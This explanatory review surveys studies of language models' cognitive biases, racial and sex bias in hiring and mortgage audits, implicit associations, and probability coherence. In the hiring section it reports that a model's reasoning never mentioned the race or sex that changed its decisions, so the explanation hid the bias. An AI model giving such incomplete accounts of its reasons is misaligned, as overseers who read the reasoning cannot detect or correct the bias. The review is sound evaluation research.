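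Every model was significantly biased on some of the tests. The average scores across models were 0.41 for framing, 0.39 for anchoring and 0.33 for loss aversion. Scores varied widely between models, with GPT-4o scoring 0.62 on loss aversion and Gemini 1.5 Pro 0.01. Larger or more capable models were not clearly less biased. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model, looked relatively unbiased, but it failed to choose an option in 33% of tests.

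Knipper and colleagues tested 45 models on eight biases. They worked with psychologists to write 220 scenario templates, filled each in 25 ways and wrote every result at five levels of detail. This produced 27,500 prompts for each model and temperature setting, and about 2.8 million responses in total. Models answered in free text, and a program inferred each choice from which options the model mentioned and whether the words around them were positive or negative.

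The share of answers consistent with a bias ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model. The highest rates are hard to interpret without control versions, because guessing can also produce biased answers. A model that guessed on the surgeon vignette would give the biased answer half the time. In another example, a group starts laughing as you enter the room, and you must decide whether this is good, bad or neither. Both "good" and "bad" count as biased, so a model that guessed would give a biased answer two times in three. The smallest models' high rates may therefore reflect guessing as much as any human-like tendency, which would also help explain why bias fell most steeply with size among models of up to 32 billion parameters.

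The scoring standard matters for the stronger models too. GPT-4.1 gave biased answers to 1% of the prompts on confirmation bias, which test whether a model holds on to an existing belief, but to 47% of those on representativeness, or judging by resemblance to a type. In one representativeness example, the model is told that one of two people is an electrician and the other a therapist, and that one wears overalls and the other a dress shirt. Knipper and colleagues consider both people equally likely to be the therapist, so they mark choosing the one in the dress shirt as biased. But if electricians wear overalls to work more often than therapists do, that answer is the more probable one.

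More detailed prompts usually reduced bias. On tests of availability bias, the habit of judging an event's likelihood by how easily an example comes to mind, the share of biased answers fell from 28% with the least detailed prompts to 13% at the fourth level of detail. But the share rose from 33% to 48% by the third level on tests of the tendency to blame a person's character for behavior that the situation may explain.

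### Preferences and beliefs

A single average over many biases can hide opposite trends. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) separated six questions about preferences, such as which gamble to take, from ten about beliefs, such as how likely an event is. Most of the questions came from classic experiments, and the researchers collected 100 responses to each from 12 models. GPT-3.5 Turbo dates from 2022 and the other eleven from 2023 and 2024, so the results are for models several generations old.

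One of the preference questions is a pair of gambles that Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979. In scenario A, the model has received $1,000 and chooses between a 50% chance of winning another $1,000 and a certain gain of $500. In scenario B, it has received $2,000 and chooses between a 50% chance of losing $1,000 and a certain loss of $500. In both scenarios, the gamble leaves the model with either $1,000 or $2,000, and the certain option leaves it with $1,500. Most people take the certain gain in scenario A but gamble in scenario B, so their choice depends on whether the question is worded in terms of gains or losses.

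Bini and colleagues put both scenarios into one prompt, with an instruction to treat them separately. They label a response "rational" if the model chooses the certain option both times, "human-like" if it shows the usual human reversal, and "other" if it chooses anything else. This definition of "rational" is slightly too strict, since a risk-seeking agent could gamble both times without violating expected utility theory. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the human-like pair of answers in all 100 responses, while Llama 3 70B chose the certain option both times in all 100.

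Share of human-like answers from the largest recent model in each family:

| Question | Type | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The $1,000 and $2,000 gambles | Preference | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Loss aversion | Preference | 0% | 66% | 88% | 0% |
| Avoiding gambles with unknown odds | Preference | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Anchoring | Belief | 0% | 57% | 0% | 100% |
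| Expecting a run of luck to even out | Belief | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Across the four families, newer models gave more human-like answers than their predecessors to preference questions, but fewer human-like answers to belief questions. Claude 2 gave mainly human-like answers to one of the six preference questions, the small Claude 3 Haiku to three and the large Claude 3 Opus to four. Gemini 1.0 Pro gave mainly rational answers to two of the ten belief questions, the small Gemini 1.5 Flash to five and the large Gemini 1.5 Pro to all ten.

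The effect of model size on preferences is less certain than the effect of model generation. Larger models gave significantly fewer rational answers to preference questions than smaller models of the same generation, but the increase in human-like answers was not statistically significant. The size comparison also relies on unofficial size estimates for most of the models and treats GPT-4o as a smaller version of GPT-4.

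Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may have made the models' preferences more human-like, while more data and computing power helped them answer belief questions correctly. They did not test either explanation. Their belief questions mostly have answers that a model can calculate or find in a textbook, so part of the contrast may reflect whether a question has a known solution. When they asked models to forecast a random series from a chart, the larger models' forecasts were nearly unbiased one step ahead. Five steps ahead, their forecasts overstated how strongly past values persist, as people's forecasts do.

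### Whether longer thinking reduces bias

Many psychologists attribute anchoring and framing to fast, intuitive judgment, which slower deliberation can correct. If the same is true of models, a reasoning model should become less biased as it writes more intermediate thinking. Kraishan tested this in 12,350 model calls, using 30 of Malberg and colleagues' vignettes, five for each of six biases. The seven models included versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek and Qwen3. Each model answered every version of a vignette ten times per setting. For the reasoning models, the settings included several limits on thinking, up to 8,192 tokens.

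The limits did not control the amount of thinking well. Claude used 437 tokens on average under the lowest positive limit and only 620 under the highest. GPT-5.1 used about 117 whatever the limit, and DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded theirs. Kraishan therefore compared bias with the number of tokens each model actually used, and found no reliable reduction in bias in any model as that number rose.

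Reasoning models were no less biased than non-reasoning ones. The average size of their scores was 0.031 higher (95% confidence interval −0.010 to 0.074). For comparison, GPT-5.1 scored 0.243 without thinking and 0.299 with it. The interval suggests that any reduction in bias on these 30 vignettes is small, but Kraishan's data cover only fairly short thinking, averaging no more than about 3,400 tokens on any vignette.

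Other experiments found that reasoning helps with particular tasks. In Knipper and colleagues' data, the reasoning model QwQ-32B gave biased answers to 18% of framing prompts, compared with 40% for Qwen2.5-32B, a non-reasoning model of the same size. They saw no comparable gain on the other biases. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) had models bargain over goods and told some sellers to open with a price above their target. In one apartment negotiation, raising the opening price from $2,550 to $2,750 raised the final price from $2,150 to $2,450.

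Takenami and colleagues scored the buyer's result on a scale from 0, the highest price it should accept, to 1, its target price. High opening offers lowered Qwen2.5's score by 0.41 points, but lowered the score of QwQ, a reasoning model derived from it, by only 0.26. They lowered the scores of GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 by about 0.4 points each.

One possible explanation is that thinking helps when it can expose a definite mistake. A model that works through the surgeon vignette will find that 89% is more than 83%, but an advertising budget has no correct figure to find, and a model that thinks about it may just produce reasons for an allocation near the anchor.

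### Earlier scores as anchors for model graders

Developers often use one model to grade the work of another, and the grader may see a score from an earlier round. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a score changes the grade. They asked eight models to grade 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the passing mark. In the control, the model saw only the task, the text and the grading criteria. In the treatment, it also saw an attempt number, a prior score and a note saying the text was a revision. The texts were the same in both conditions, and the researchers drew the prior score at random from below the passing mark, so it carried no information about the text. They attempted 192,000 evaluations.

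Seven of the eight models gave lower average grades when shown the note. Claude Sonnet 4.5's grades fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, while Llama 3.1 8B's barely changed. The share of texts that passed fell by 22 percentage points with Claude as the grader and by 14 with GPT-4.1. Kapetanovic and colleagues based their intervals on the 20 texts, not on the number of grades.

The pattern differs from the one Tversky and Kahneman found in people. For one piece of creative writing, the probability that GPT-4.1 would give a score starting with 5 fell from 93% to almost zero when the note appeared, and the model gave a 4 instead. This happened whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9. With ordinary anchoring, a prior score of 1.0 should lower the grade more than one of 3.9. GPT-4.1 may instead have treated the note as a sign that an earlier grader had rejected the text, and a real rejection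 would be relevant evidence. Either way, the note would keep a developer from getting an independent second grade.

The effect also appeared in real data from a company that checks marketing messages against its rules. Human reviewers had labeled 441 messages, and an older model had misclassified 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of those errors when it judged the messages without a label, but only 11.3% when it saw the older model's wrong label. GPT-4.1 judged 167 of the other 219 messages correctly without a label. When the researchers showed it a wrong label, it switched to that label in 17 of those 167 cases, or about 10%.

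### Debiasing by instruction

Bini and colleagues tested whether a prompt could reduce bias by adding one sentence that asked the model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility. Averaged over the 12 models, the share of rational answers rose by 4.3 percentage points on preference questions and 3.3 points on belief questions, though the second increase was only weakly significant. These gains are modest, given that the larger models gave human-like answers to at least half of the preference questions.

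On three questions about gambles, adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility to the one-sentence instruction had no benefit. Adding a summary of typical human errors, with an instruction to avoid them, lowered the share of rational answers by about 29 percentage points and raised the share of human-like ones by about 20. Bini and colleagues attribute this to information overload. A description of human errors may also make those errors more likely, since a language model tends to continue in line with its prompt.

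Warnings about a specific cue have had mixed results. When Kapetanovic and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to disregard prior scores and revision notes, its grades for a summary still fell by 0.46 points, compared with 0.43 without the warning. Asking for step-by-step analysis increased the drop to 0.63. On the company's messages, however, the warning eliminated the average loss of accuracy from seeing a wrong label. Takenami and colleagues found that buyers who knew about the seller's tactic negotiated better prices, but GPT-4o still lost 0.32 points, compared with 0.38 without the warning. Only QwQ, with both reasoning and the warning, lost nothing on average.

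The type of bias also matters. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with prompts that discouraged a bias and prompts that encouraged it. The discouraging prompts made choices in opinion questions less dependent on the order of the options, improving the score by 40.5 percentage points. But on judgment tasks from Malberg and colleagues' collection, accuracy was 4.4 points lower with these prompts. Huang and colleagues then changed the internal state of two of the models directly, which reduced biased answers by 26–32%, but in one of them, correcting judgment biases this way lowered performance on other tasks by up to 19 points.

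Kraishan tried a more mechanical instruction, asking models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring scores fell on all five vignettes, but only by 0.015 on average, from a typical score of 0.163. A grading system can easily remove the anchor completely by leaving the earlier score out of the prompt.

### Reversals and the human checklist

Kraishan's signed scores suggest that current models may differ from the human pattern in direction as well as size. The table shows the average over all models and settings, with a *p*-value corrected for testing six biases.

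| Bias | Average *s* | Corrected *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.163 | 0.037 |
| Framing | −0.336 | 0.010 |
| Loss aversion | −0.586 | 0.256 |
| Confirmation | −0.139 | 0.227 |
| Escalation (the sunk-cost effect) | −0.070 | 0.197 |
| Availability | −0.035 | 0.256 |

Only anchoring ran in the human direction. Framing was reliably reversed, and three other biases were negative in all seven models without reaching significance.

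Five vignettes per bias provide little evidence. With five independent observations, an average must be 2.78 standard errors from zero to reach the usual 5% level, compared with 1.96 in a large sample. A simpler test, which counts only how many vignettes shift each way, can never reach that level, because all five would shift in the same direction with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.25%, even if there were no bias. The small sample is why loss aversion, which has the largest average, is not significant. Kraishan gives an interval of 0.111 to 0.215 for anchoring, but the standard formula for five observations gives about 0.07 to 0.25.

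Chance in the selection of vignettes could make all seven models lean the same way, although Kraishan argues that it would not. The models all answered the same five vignettes per bias, and if those vignettes happen to make one option more attractive for some unrelated reason, every model may lean toward it.

The framing result also conflicts with the average of +0.41 that Malberg and colleagues found with the full set of vignettes. Kraishan points out that the new study tested more recent models, sampled each answer ten times and used few vignettes. A difference between the formulas could also explain the conflict. The most common form of Malberg and colleagues' formula multiplies *k* by the control answer minus the treatment answer, while Kraishan's multiplies it by the treatment mean minus the control mean. Kraishan took *k* from their benchmark, and if its sign was not flipped to suit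 the new formula, an ordinary framing effect would appear as a reversal. Kraishan states that positive scores always mean the human direction but prints no framing vignette with the models' answers, so the reversal needs checking against the released data.

A signed score at least shows a reversal, where a model's bias runs in the opposite direction from people's. Knipper and colleagues instead count only answers in the human direction, and *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) gives 1 point for a biased answer, 0.5 for an ambiguous one and 0 for the correct one. Suppose favorable wording would raise a person's answer on a seven-point scale but lowers a model's average from 5 to 3. The model's signed score is (3 − 5)/6, or −0.33. A score that counts only human-direction errors would be zero, the same as for a model unaffected by the wording. Using signed scores, Malberg and colleagues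 found strongly negative averages for status-quo bias, because the models tended to choose change where people tend to keep things as they are.

Signed scores can mislead too if a researcher reports only their average. A model that scores +0.3 on half the vignettes and −0.3 on the other half averages zero, although the wording affects every answer. The scores for individual vignettes would show this.

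Kraishan concludes that the list of human biases is the wrong checklist for models. Tests based on the list do have decades of human results for comparison, and their cues are common in practice, such as a suggested budget in a prompt or a crossed-out price shown to a shopping agent. But the selection reflects human psychology and, in Malberg and colleagues' case, what management researchers write about. It would not have led anyone to look for a model that answers "B" whichever option carries that letter, or for a grader that reacts to the presence of an earlier score but hardly to its value. The list is therefore more useful as a source of cues to vary than as a list of errors to expect. An audit can test the same cues for shifts in either direction and add others from the prompts the model will receive.

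## Tests for social bias: changing a person's name, group or background

Social bias means treating people differently, or associating them with different things, depending on their group, such as sex or race. Researchers test for it with paired control and treatment versions, as they do for cognitive biases, but change the person described.

The design comes from labor economics. In 2004 Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported answering job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. Some had names common among White Americans, such as Emily and Greg, and others had names common among Black Americans, such as Lakisha and Jamal. Résumés with the White names received 50% more callbacks. Economists call this an audit or correspondence experiment. It is easier to run on a language model, because an employer would notice two résumés that differed only in name, whereas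 a model that starts each conversation afresh can be given both.

### One audit with 1,000 pairs

Suppose a researcher writes 1,000 résumés, gives each one a White name and then a Black name, and asks a model whether to invite the candidate to an interview.

| | Black name: yes | Black name: no |
|---|---|---|
| **White name: yes** | 460 | 80 |
| **White name: no** | 50 | 410 |

The model invites 540 candidates with White names and 510 with Black names, so the gap is 3 percentage points. Only the 130 pairs with different decisions contribute to it. If *b* and *c* are the two kinds of differing pair and *n* is the number of pairs, then

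gap = (*b* − *c*)/*n* and standard error = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*

The standard error is √(130 − 0.9)/1,000, or 1.1 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.8 to 5.2 points. If the two groups of names had been on 2,000 unrelated résumés, the standard error would be 2.2 points and the interval would include zero.

The ratio of selection rates is 51/54, or 0.94. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 suggests that a selection procedure harms a group. The gap and the ratio can give very different impressions. Invitation rates of 6% and 3% also differ by 3 points, but their ratio is 0.5. Loan approval rates of 97% and 94% have a ratio of 0.97, which looks harmless, although the lender rejects one group twice as often as the other. An audit should therefore report both groups' rates.

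### Hiring audits and the direction of the gap

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran this experiment on 14 models. They built four pairs of candidates for each of about 6,000 real US job postings, and told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no". OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, favored White names by 2.12 percentage points, slightly more than the 1.6 points economists had found at 108 large US companies.

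Of the 13 later models, nine favored Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and the other four showed no clear gap. The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5 Turbo favored men by 1.9 points, while ten of the twelve later models tested favored women, by up to 5.8 points for Claude 3 Haiku. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first reversed the bias and then began to remove it, since GPT-5.4 mini had no gap on either race or sex. They did not test this explanation, and the trend starts from a single 2023 model, which is weak evidence about that whole generation.

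Other audits find bias in different directions within one experiment. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) describes a large 2025 study in which several models gave higher scores to women's names but lower scores to Black men's names. Evidence from India is also mixed. One study found that models shortlisted more candidates with dominant-caste names, while another found no significant effect of names that signal caste, gender or region.

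The wording of the job advertisement can also reverse the direction of the bias. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), when each candidate's group was stated outright, models favored non-White candidates if the advertisement used inclusive language. Advertisements that stressed "cultural fit" had the opposite effect. A single figure for a model's racial bias would average these two effects together.

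### Mortgage decisions

Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, tested LLMs for racial bias in mortgage decisions. They took 1,000 real US mortgage applications from 2022 and made six versions of each, combining two races with three credit scores. The model had to approve or reject each loan and choose an interest rate. The main tests used GPT-4 Turbo and stated the applicant's race in the application.

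GPT-4 Turbo approved Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than otherwise identical White applicants and charged them interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. Because credit scores also varied, Bowen and colleagues could compare the approval gap with the effect of credit score. The gap was as large as the effect of lowering a White applicant's score by about 120 points. It was larger, at 13.3 percentage points, for applicants with credit scores one standard deviation below the average.

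Hispanic applicants also did worse than White applicants, but by a smaller margin, and Asian applicants did about as well as White applicants. Stating that an applicant was 70 instead of 30 lowered approval by 1.6 points, while stating the applicant's sex made no significant difference.

All eight models tested, from 2023 and 2024, recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants. Claude 3 Opus answered almost every prompt about a White applicant but only 74% of those about a Black applicant, so refusals may have distorted its 9.8-point approval gap.

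Adding the sentence "You should use no bias in making this decision" eliminated GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap and cut the interest gap from 0.35 to 0.14 points. An instruction to comply with fair-lending laws removed only about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the interest gap.

### Whether a null result holds in use

The instruction worked in a bare prompt that contained a few lines of financial data and two questions. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether such instructions still work when the prompt resembles one an employer would write. They gave models real résumés with altered names, and every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. In simple prompts, differences in interview rates between groups were close to zero. The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description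 of its culture from its public careers page to the prompts.

With Meta's description, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash all developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 percentage points. The gap for Mistral Small, an open model, grew from 2 points to 11. Across the study, gaps reached 12 points and always favored Black candidates over White ones and women over men. The gaps stayed about the same size after the researchers removed language about diversity from Meta's page. The instructions against bias can't fully explain the direction of the gaps, since Gao and colleagues found gaps in the same direction without any such instruction.

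Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap when the prompt included Meta's description, but the gap returned when the models were also told to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or sex, and the model never mentioned either in its reasoning. An employer who read that reasoning would have missed the bias, which the study found by comparing decisions on paired résumés.

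For open models, they also tried changing the internal state directly. They compared a model's average state on texts about Black and White people, which gives a direction **u** associated with race, and did the same for sex. During each decision they moved the model's state **v** to the midpoint *b* between the two groups along that direction:

**v**′ = **v** − (**v**·**u** − *b*)**u**

This kept the gaps below 2.5 points, and usually below 1, but lowered scores on a general knowledge test by up to 3.7 points. Customers of commercial models normally can't make this change, so they have to rely on the developer or test their own prompts.

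The most recent of these audits, *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), found almost no evidence of racial bias. It tested five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, with 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage. The models rated applicants one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between racial groups was significant after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, the gap in yes-or-no decisions was −0.2 percentage points, with an interval from −0.5 to 0.2.

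A null result is informative only if the experiment could have found a bias. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore planted known disparities in the triage rankings. They estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 positions at 0.48 and one of 0.10 at 0.08, but the interval for the smaller one included zero. They also calculated that a penalty of up to 0.052 positions in a ranking of four could still be undetected in the hiring data.

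The models ranked four applications equal every time when only the names differed. They also did so when only a hobby differed, so the ties are not evidence about race in particular. The informative rankings mixed candidates of different quality, and balanced quality and list position across groups. This design also made the audit harder for a model to recognize as a test. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 positions, an effect at least comparable to the largest difference between groups.

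When an audit compares many groups, it is easy to make the opposite mistake and take noise for bias. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) gave each applicant six names that signaled different combinations of race and sex. Even if names have no effect, the spread between the highest and lowest of six random scores is on average 2.25 times as large as the difference between two. An early draft of the study found that the spread across the six names was 2.4 times the difference between two repeated runs, which looked like substantial bias. After correcting for the number of names, they found only small effects in hiring, where White men's names scored lowest.

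The table gives the direction of the racial gap in the main audits.

| Audit | Models and setting | Result for race |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo, hiring | White names favored by 2.1 points |
| Gao and colleagues | 13 later models, hiring | Black names favored by up to 3.0 points, or no clear gap |
| Bowen and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo, mortgages, race stated | White applicants favored by 8.5 points |
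| Bowen and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo, mortgages, names only | White names favored by 1.3 points |
| Karvonen and Marks | Three commercial models, hiring, Meta's description | Black candidates favored by 6 to 9 points |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Five 2026 models, hiring | No significant gap |

These audits differ in model, task, cue and prompt, so the table can't show which of these differences changes the direction of the bias. The null result for the 2026 models is encouraging, but it comes from short prompts, mostly with reasoning switched off. The older models Karvonen and Marks tested also looked fair in short prompts. A company that wants to know how its system treats applicants should run the pairs through the full prompt it uses, including its job descriptions and selection targets.

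### Associations behind neutral answers

Language models often give neutral answers to direct questions about groups. In one test, GPT-4 was asked which of two people had done something discreditable. When the text gave no evidence, it correctly answered 98% of the time that there was not enough information. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) turned to psychology for a less direct measure.

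In the implicit association test, people sort words as fast as they can with two keys. Someone who sorts faster when "flower" shares a key with "pleasant" than when it shares one with "unpleasant" is assumed to associate flowers with pleasantness. Psychologists use the same procedure with social groups. Bai and colleagues replaced reaction times with word choices. They gave the model a shuffled list of words and two labels, such as "girl" and "boy", and asked it to write one label after each word.

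In one reply, GPT-4 wrote "girl" after seven school subjects, five of them in the arts and humanities, and "boy" after seven others, five of them in science. The score adds the two stereotypical shares and subtracts 1:

5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43

A score of 0 means no association, 1 means that every pairing fits the stereotype, and −1 means that every pairing contradicts it. Bai and colleagues tested eight models from 2023 and 2024 on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. On average, they found stereotypical associations for 19 of the 21. In one reply about race, GPT-4 wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones.

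The test has no neutral option, and a model that leans only slightly toward one label may choose it nearly every time. A high score therefore shows that the lean is consistent, not that it is strong or affects decisions. To study decisions, Bai and colleagues had the models assign people to roles. For example, a model wrote profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then suggested who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. Most models tended to give Ben the management workshop. GPT-4 was less biased when it judged one person at a time with a yes or no. It approved of women studying science 91% of the time and humanities 100% of the time.

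Bai and colleagues then had GPT-4 take the word test and make the decision in the same prompt. A score one unit higher on the word test multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by *e*^0.986, or 2.68. If the probability of such a decision were 50% at a score of 0, it would be 73% at a score of 1. This evidence is limited because GPT-4 had just written its word pairs when it made the decision and may simply have stayed consistent with them. The decisions also used the same concepts as the word test, which makes them less realistic, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge. They recommend the word test as a first indicator of where to look for bias.

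A model can associate a group with negative words and still favor its members when choosing whom to interview, so the word test shouldn't replace a test of decisions. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) gave the word test to newer models, using 15 of the stereotypes. Claude Opus 4.1 had an average score of 0.59 without reasoning, yet the closely related Claude 4 Sonnet favored Black candidates and women in Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiments.

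Reasoning lowered Opus's score to 0.18. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 0.13, compared with 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B hardly changed. Apsel and Jones found no similar reduction for words without social content, such as "cause", which tends to appear near words for bad things. Reasoning therefore doesn't seem to weaken associations in general, but it may help some models detect that the task involves a stereotype. That would fit *Aligned but Blind*, in which Sun, Mao and colleagues found that training models to follow human values can increase bias on word tests. In ambiguous contexts, the trained models represented race less clearly in their early internal states, which probably left their safeguards inactive.

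### What a name signals

A name can suggest a person's class and age as well as race and sex. Morla and colleagues found that models identified the intended race of the names in their audit almost perfectly, but the models' impressions of social class also varied with race. A difference in how a model treats Emily and Lakisha could therefore be a reaction to presumed wealth or education.

A name can suggest class and age as well as race, so a model that turns down an applicant named Lakisha may be responding to any of these. She is turned down whatever the reason, but the reason matters for a claim about race and for choosing a remedy. Researchers can use many names per group and select them with survey ratings of race, class and age. Bowen and colleagues drew theirs from a list tested on survey participants and kept only names that more than 80% of them perceived as Black or as White. Researchers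 can also state the applicant's age and background in every version, so that the name conveys less additional information, or vary class separately from race.

Stating race avoids the ambiguity of names but may change how the model responds. In Bowen and colleagues' experiment, names alone produced an approval gap of 1.3 percentage points, less than a sixth of the gap with stated race. Either the names were a weaker signal of race, or the label changed how the model handled the application. Names are closer to the input a deployed system will receive, so the smaller gap is probably the better guide to how such a system will behave.

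Removing names doesn't remove every cue to a person's group or background. Karvonen and Marks deleted candidates' names and added membership in a college's alumni network. Models favored candidates linked to Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown and Emory. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites evidence that models also react to dialect and that the prose of anonymized résumés can reveal who wrote them. An audit that varies only names would miss bias triggered by these cues.

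### Equal treatment and equal outcomes

A paired audit tests whether the same application gets the same decision whatever the person's group (equal treatment). It can't test whether groups succeed at similar rates (equal outcomes), because it gives both groups identical applications.

Bowen and colleagues compared the two standards in conference slides from January 2026. They gave GPT-4 Turbo 1,000 approved mortgages with the borrowers' real credit scores and no mention of race. It still recommended interest rates 0.30 percentage points higher for the Black borrowers. Adjusting for credit score, debt and the size of the loan relative to the property's value reduced the difference to 0.06 points, which was not significant. A model that ignores race can therefore produce unequal outcomes when groups differ in the factors it uses. When the prompt stated the borrower's race, the adjusted difference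 was 0.43 points, which is unequal treatment.

One argument for equal treatment is that a lender should respond only to risk. The opposing argument is that credit scores partly reflect past disadvantages, so a rule that ignores race can perpetuate those disadvantages. Other fairness measures are based on errors, such as how often a lender approves people who later default, and these measures can conflict with one another.

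Suppose two groups each have 1,000 loan applicants, of whom 800 in group A and 600 in group B would repay. In each group, a lender approves 90% of those who would repay, and 90% of the borrowers it approves do repay. The groups are equal on these two measures, but the lender approves 800 people in group A and 600 in group B. The ratio of approval rates is 0.75, which would fail the four-fifths rule. The lender also approves 40% of the people who would default in group A (80 of 200), but only 15% in group B (60 of 400). If it raised approvals in group B to 800, at least 200 of those loans would default, compared with 80 in group A.

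Changing the prompt can't resolve this conflict, so whoever commissions an audit has to choose the standard before seeing the results. Paired applications are enough to test equal treatment. Comparing outcomes requires the system's decisions on a realistic pool of applicants. Comparing errors also requires data on what happened afterward, such as who repaid a loan. Repayment records usually cover only people who got a loan, so wrongful rejections are the hardest errors to measure.

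## Are a model's probabilities coherent?

Some errors in a model's probabilities can be found without any record of outcomes, because probabilities for related events must be consistent. If a model gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.6 and no rain a probability of 0.5, at least one number is wrong whatever the weather turns out to be, because the two must add up to 1. A set of probabilities is coherent if they can all belong to one belief function.

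### The Dutch book and de Finetti's theorem

The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti tied coherence to betting. Suppose a model gives rain a probability of 0.6 and no rain 0.5, and treats each probability as a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. A bettor sells the model half a ticket on rain for 0.30 and half a ticket on no rain for 0.25. The bettor collects 0.55 and pays out 0.50 whether or not it rains, so the model always loses 0.05. A Dutch book is a set of bets like this, in which each bet is fair by the model's own probabilities but together they guarantee it a loss. No money changes hands in a test, so the bets only measure the size of the contradiction.

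In general, let *p*(*E*ᵢ) be the model's probability for event *E*ᵢ, and let **1**ᵢ(ω) be 1 if the event happens in state of the world ω and 0 if it doesn't. A bettor who puts a stake *b*ᵢ on the event gains *b*ᵢ(**1**ᵢ(ω) − *p*(*E*ᵢ)), where a negative stake means selling the ticket. De Finetti's theorem states that these two conditions are equivalent:

1. No choice of stakes gives the bettor a gain in every state.
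2. Some probability measure *P* has *P*(*E*ᵢ) = *p*(*E*ᵢ) for every event.

Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes using the theorem to evaluate and train models. The score is the largest gain the bettor can guarantee per unit of total stake:

*L*(*p*) = max over *b* of min over ω of Σᵢ *b*ᵢ(**1**ᵢ(ω) − *p*(*E*ᵢ)), subject to Σᵢ |*b*ᵢ| ≤ 1

This is a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly. *L* is zero exactly when the probabilities are coherent. In the rain example, both stakes are −0.5 and *L* is 0.05. Any set of probabilities can be made coherent by moving each one by at most *L*, and no smaller limit is enough. In the rain example, they move to 0.55 and 0.45. Since the true probabilities are coherent, at least one of the model's numbers must be off by *L* or more.

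Solving for all the events together catches errors that checks on fewer events miss. Suppose a model gives each of three candidates a 0.5 chance of winning an election that only one can win. Any two of these probabilities add up to 1, which is possible, but all three add up to 1.5, so *L* is 1/6.

### One role, separate questions

A Dutch book shows a contradiction only if one believer holds all the probabilities. Two people can disagree about a startup without either being incoherent. A model told to play an enthusiastic founder may put the startup's chance of success at 0.7, and the same model told to play a skeptical investor may put its chance of failure at 0.6. The sum of 1.3 would measure how well the model plays the two roles rather than whether its probabilities are coherent. Andrews therefore recommends giving the model one role, such as a weather forecaster, for each batch of questions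 and testing coherence only within that role.

The background information also has to stay the same across questions, since a forecaster who has seen new data should change the forecast. Each question needs its own conversation, since a model that can see its earlier answer of 0.6 for rain can subtract it from 1 to get the probability of no rain.

### Early models and the pull toward 0.5

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models on 24 pairs of events. Twelve pairs were about the weather on a random day in England, such as "cold" and "rainy", and twelve were about politics and society. The models gave separate probabilities for each event and for combinations of the two. Zhu and Griffiths then added and subtracted the answers in ways that should give zero, for example

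*P*(*A*) + *P*(*B* and not *A*) − *P*(*A* or *B*) = 0

The results deviated from zero in the same pattern as people's. Sums with equal numbers of plus and minus terms were near zero on average. Sums with one extra plus term were too high, and those with two extra were too high by roughly twice as much.

A pull toward 0.5 would produce this pattern. Suppose the coherent values give 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0, but the model reports 0.8 times each value plus 0.1. Its answers then give 0.34 + 0.26 − 0.50 = 0.10. The extra 0.1 in each term cancels only if the formula has as many plus terms as minus terms.

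Zhu and Griffiths suggest that models, like people, behave as if they combined a few imagined samples with a prior belief centered on 0.5. A rival theory, in which random noise corrupts the samples, predicts the same pattern, and their data do not clearly distinguish the two theories. The larger model in each family was more coherent, but none was fully coherent.

### Checking linked forecasts

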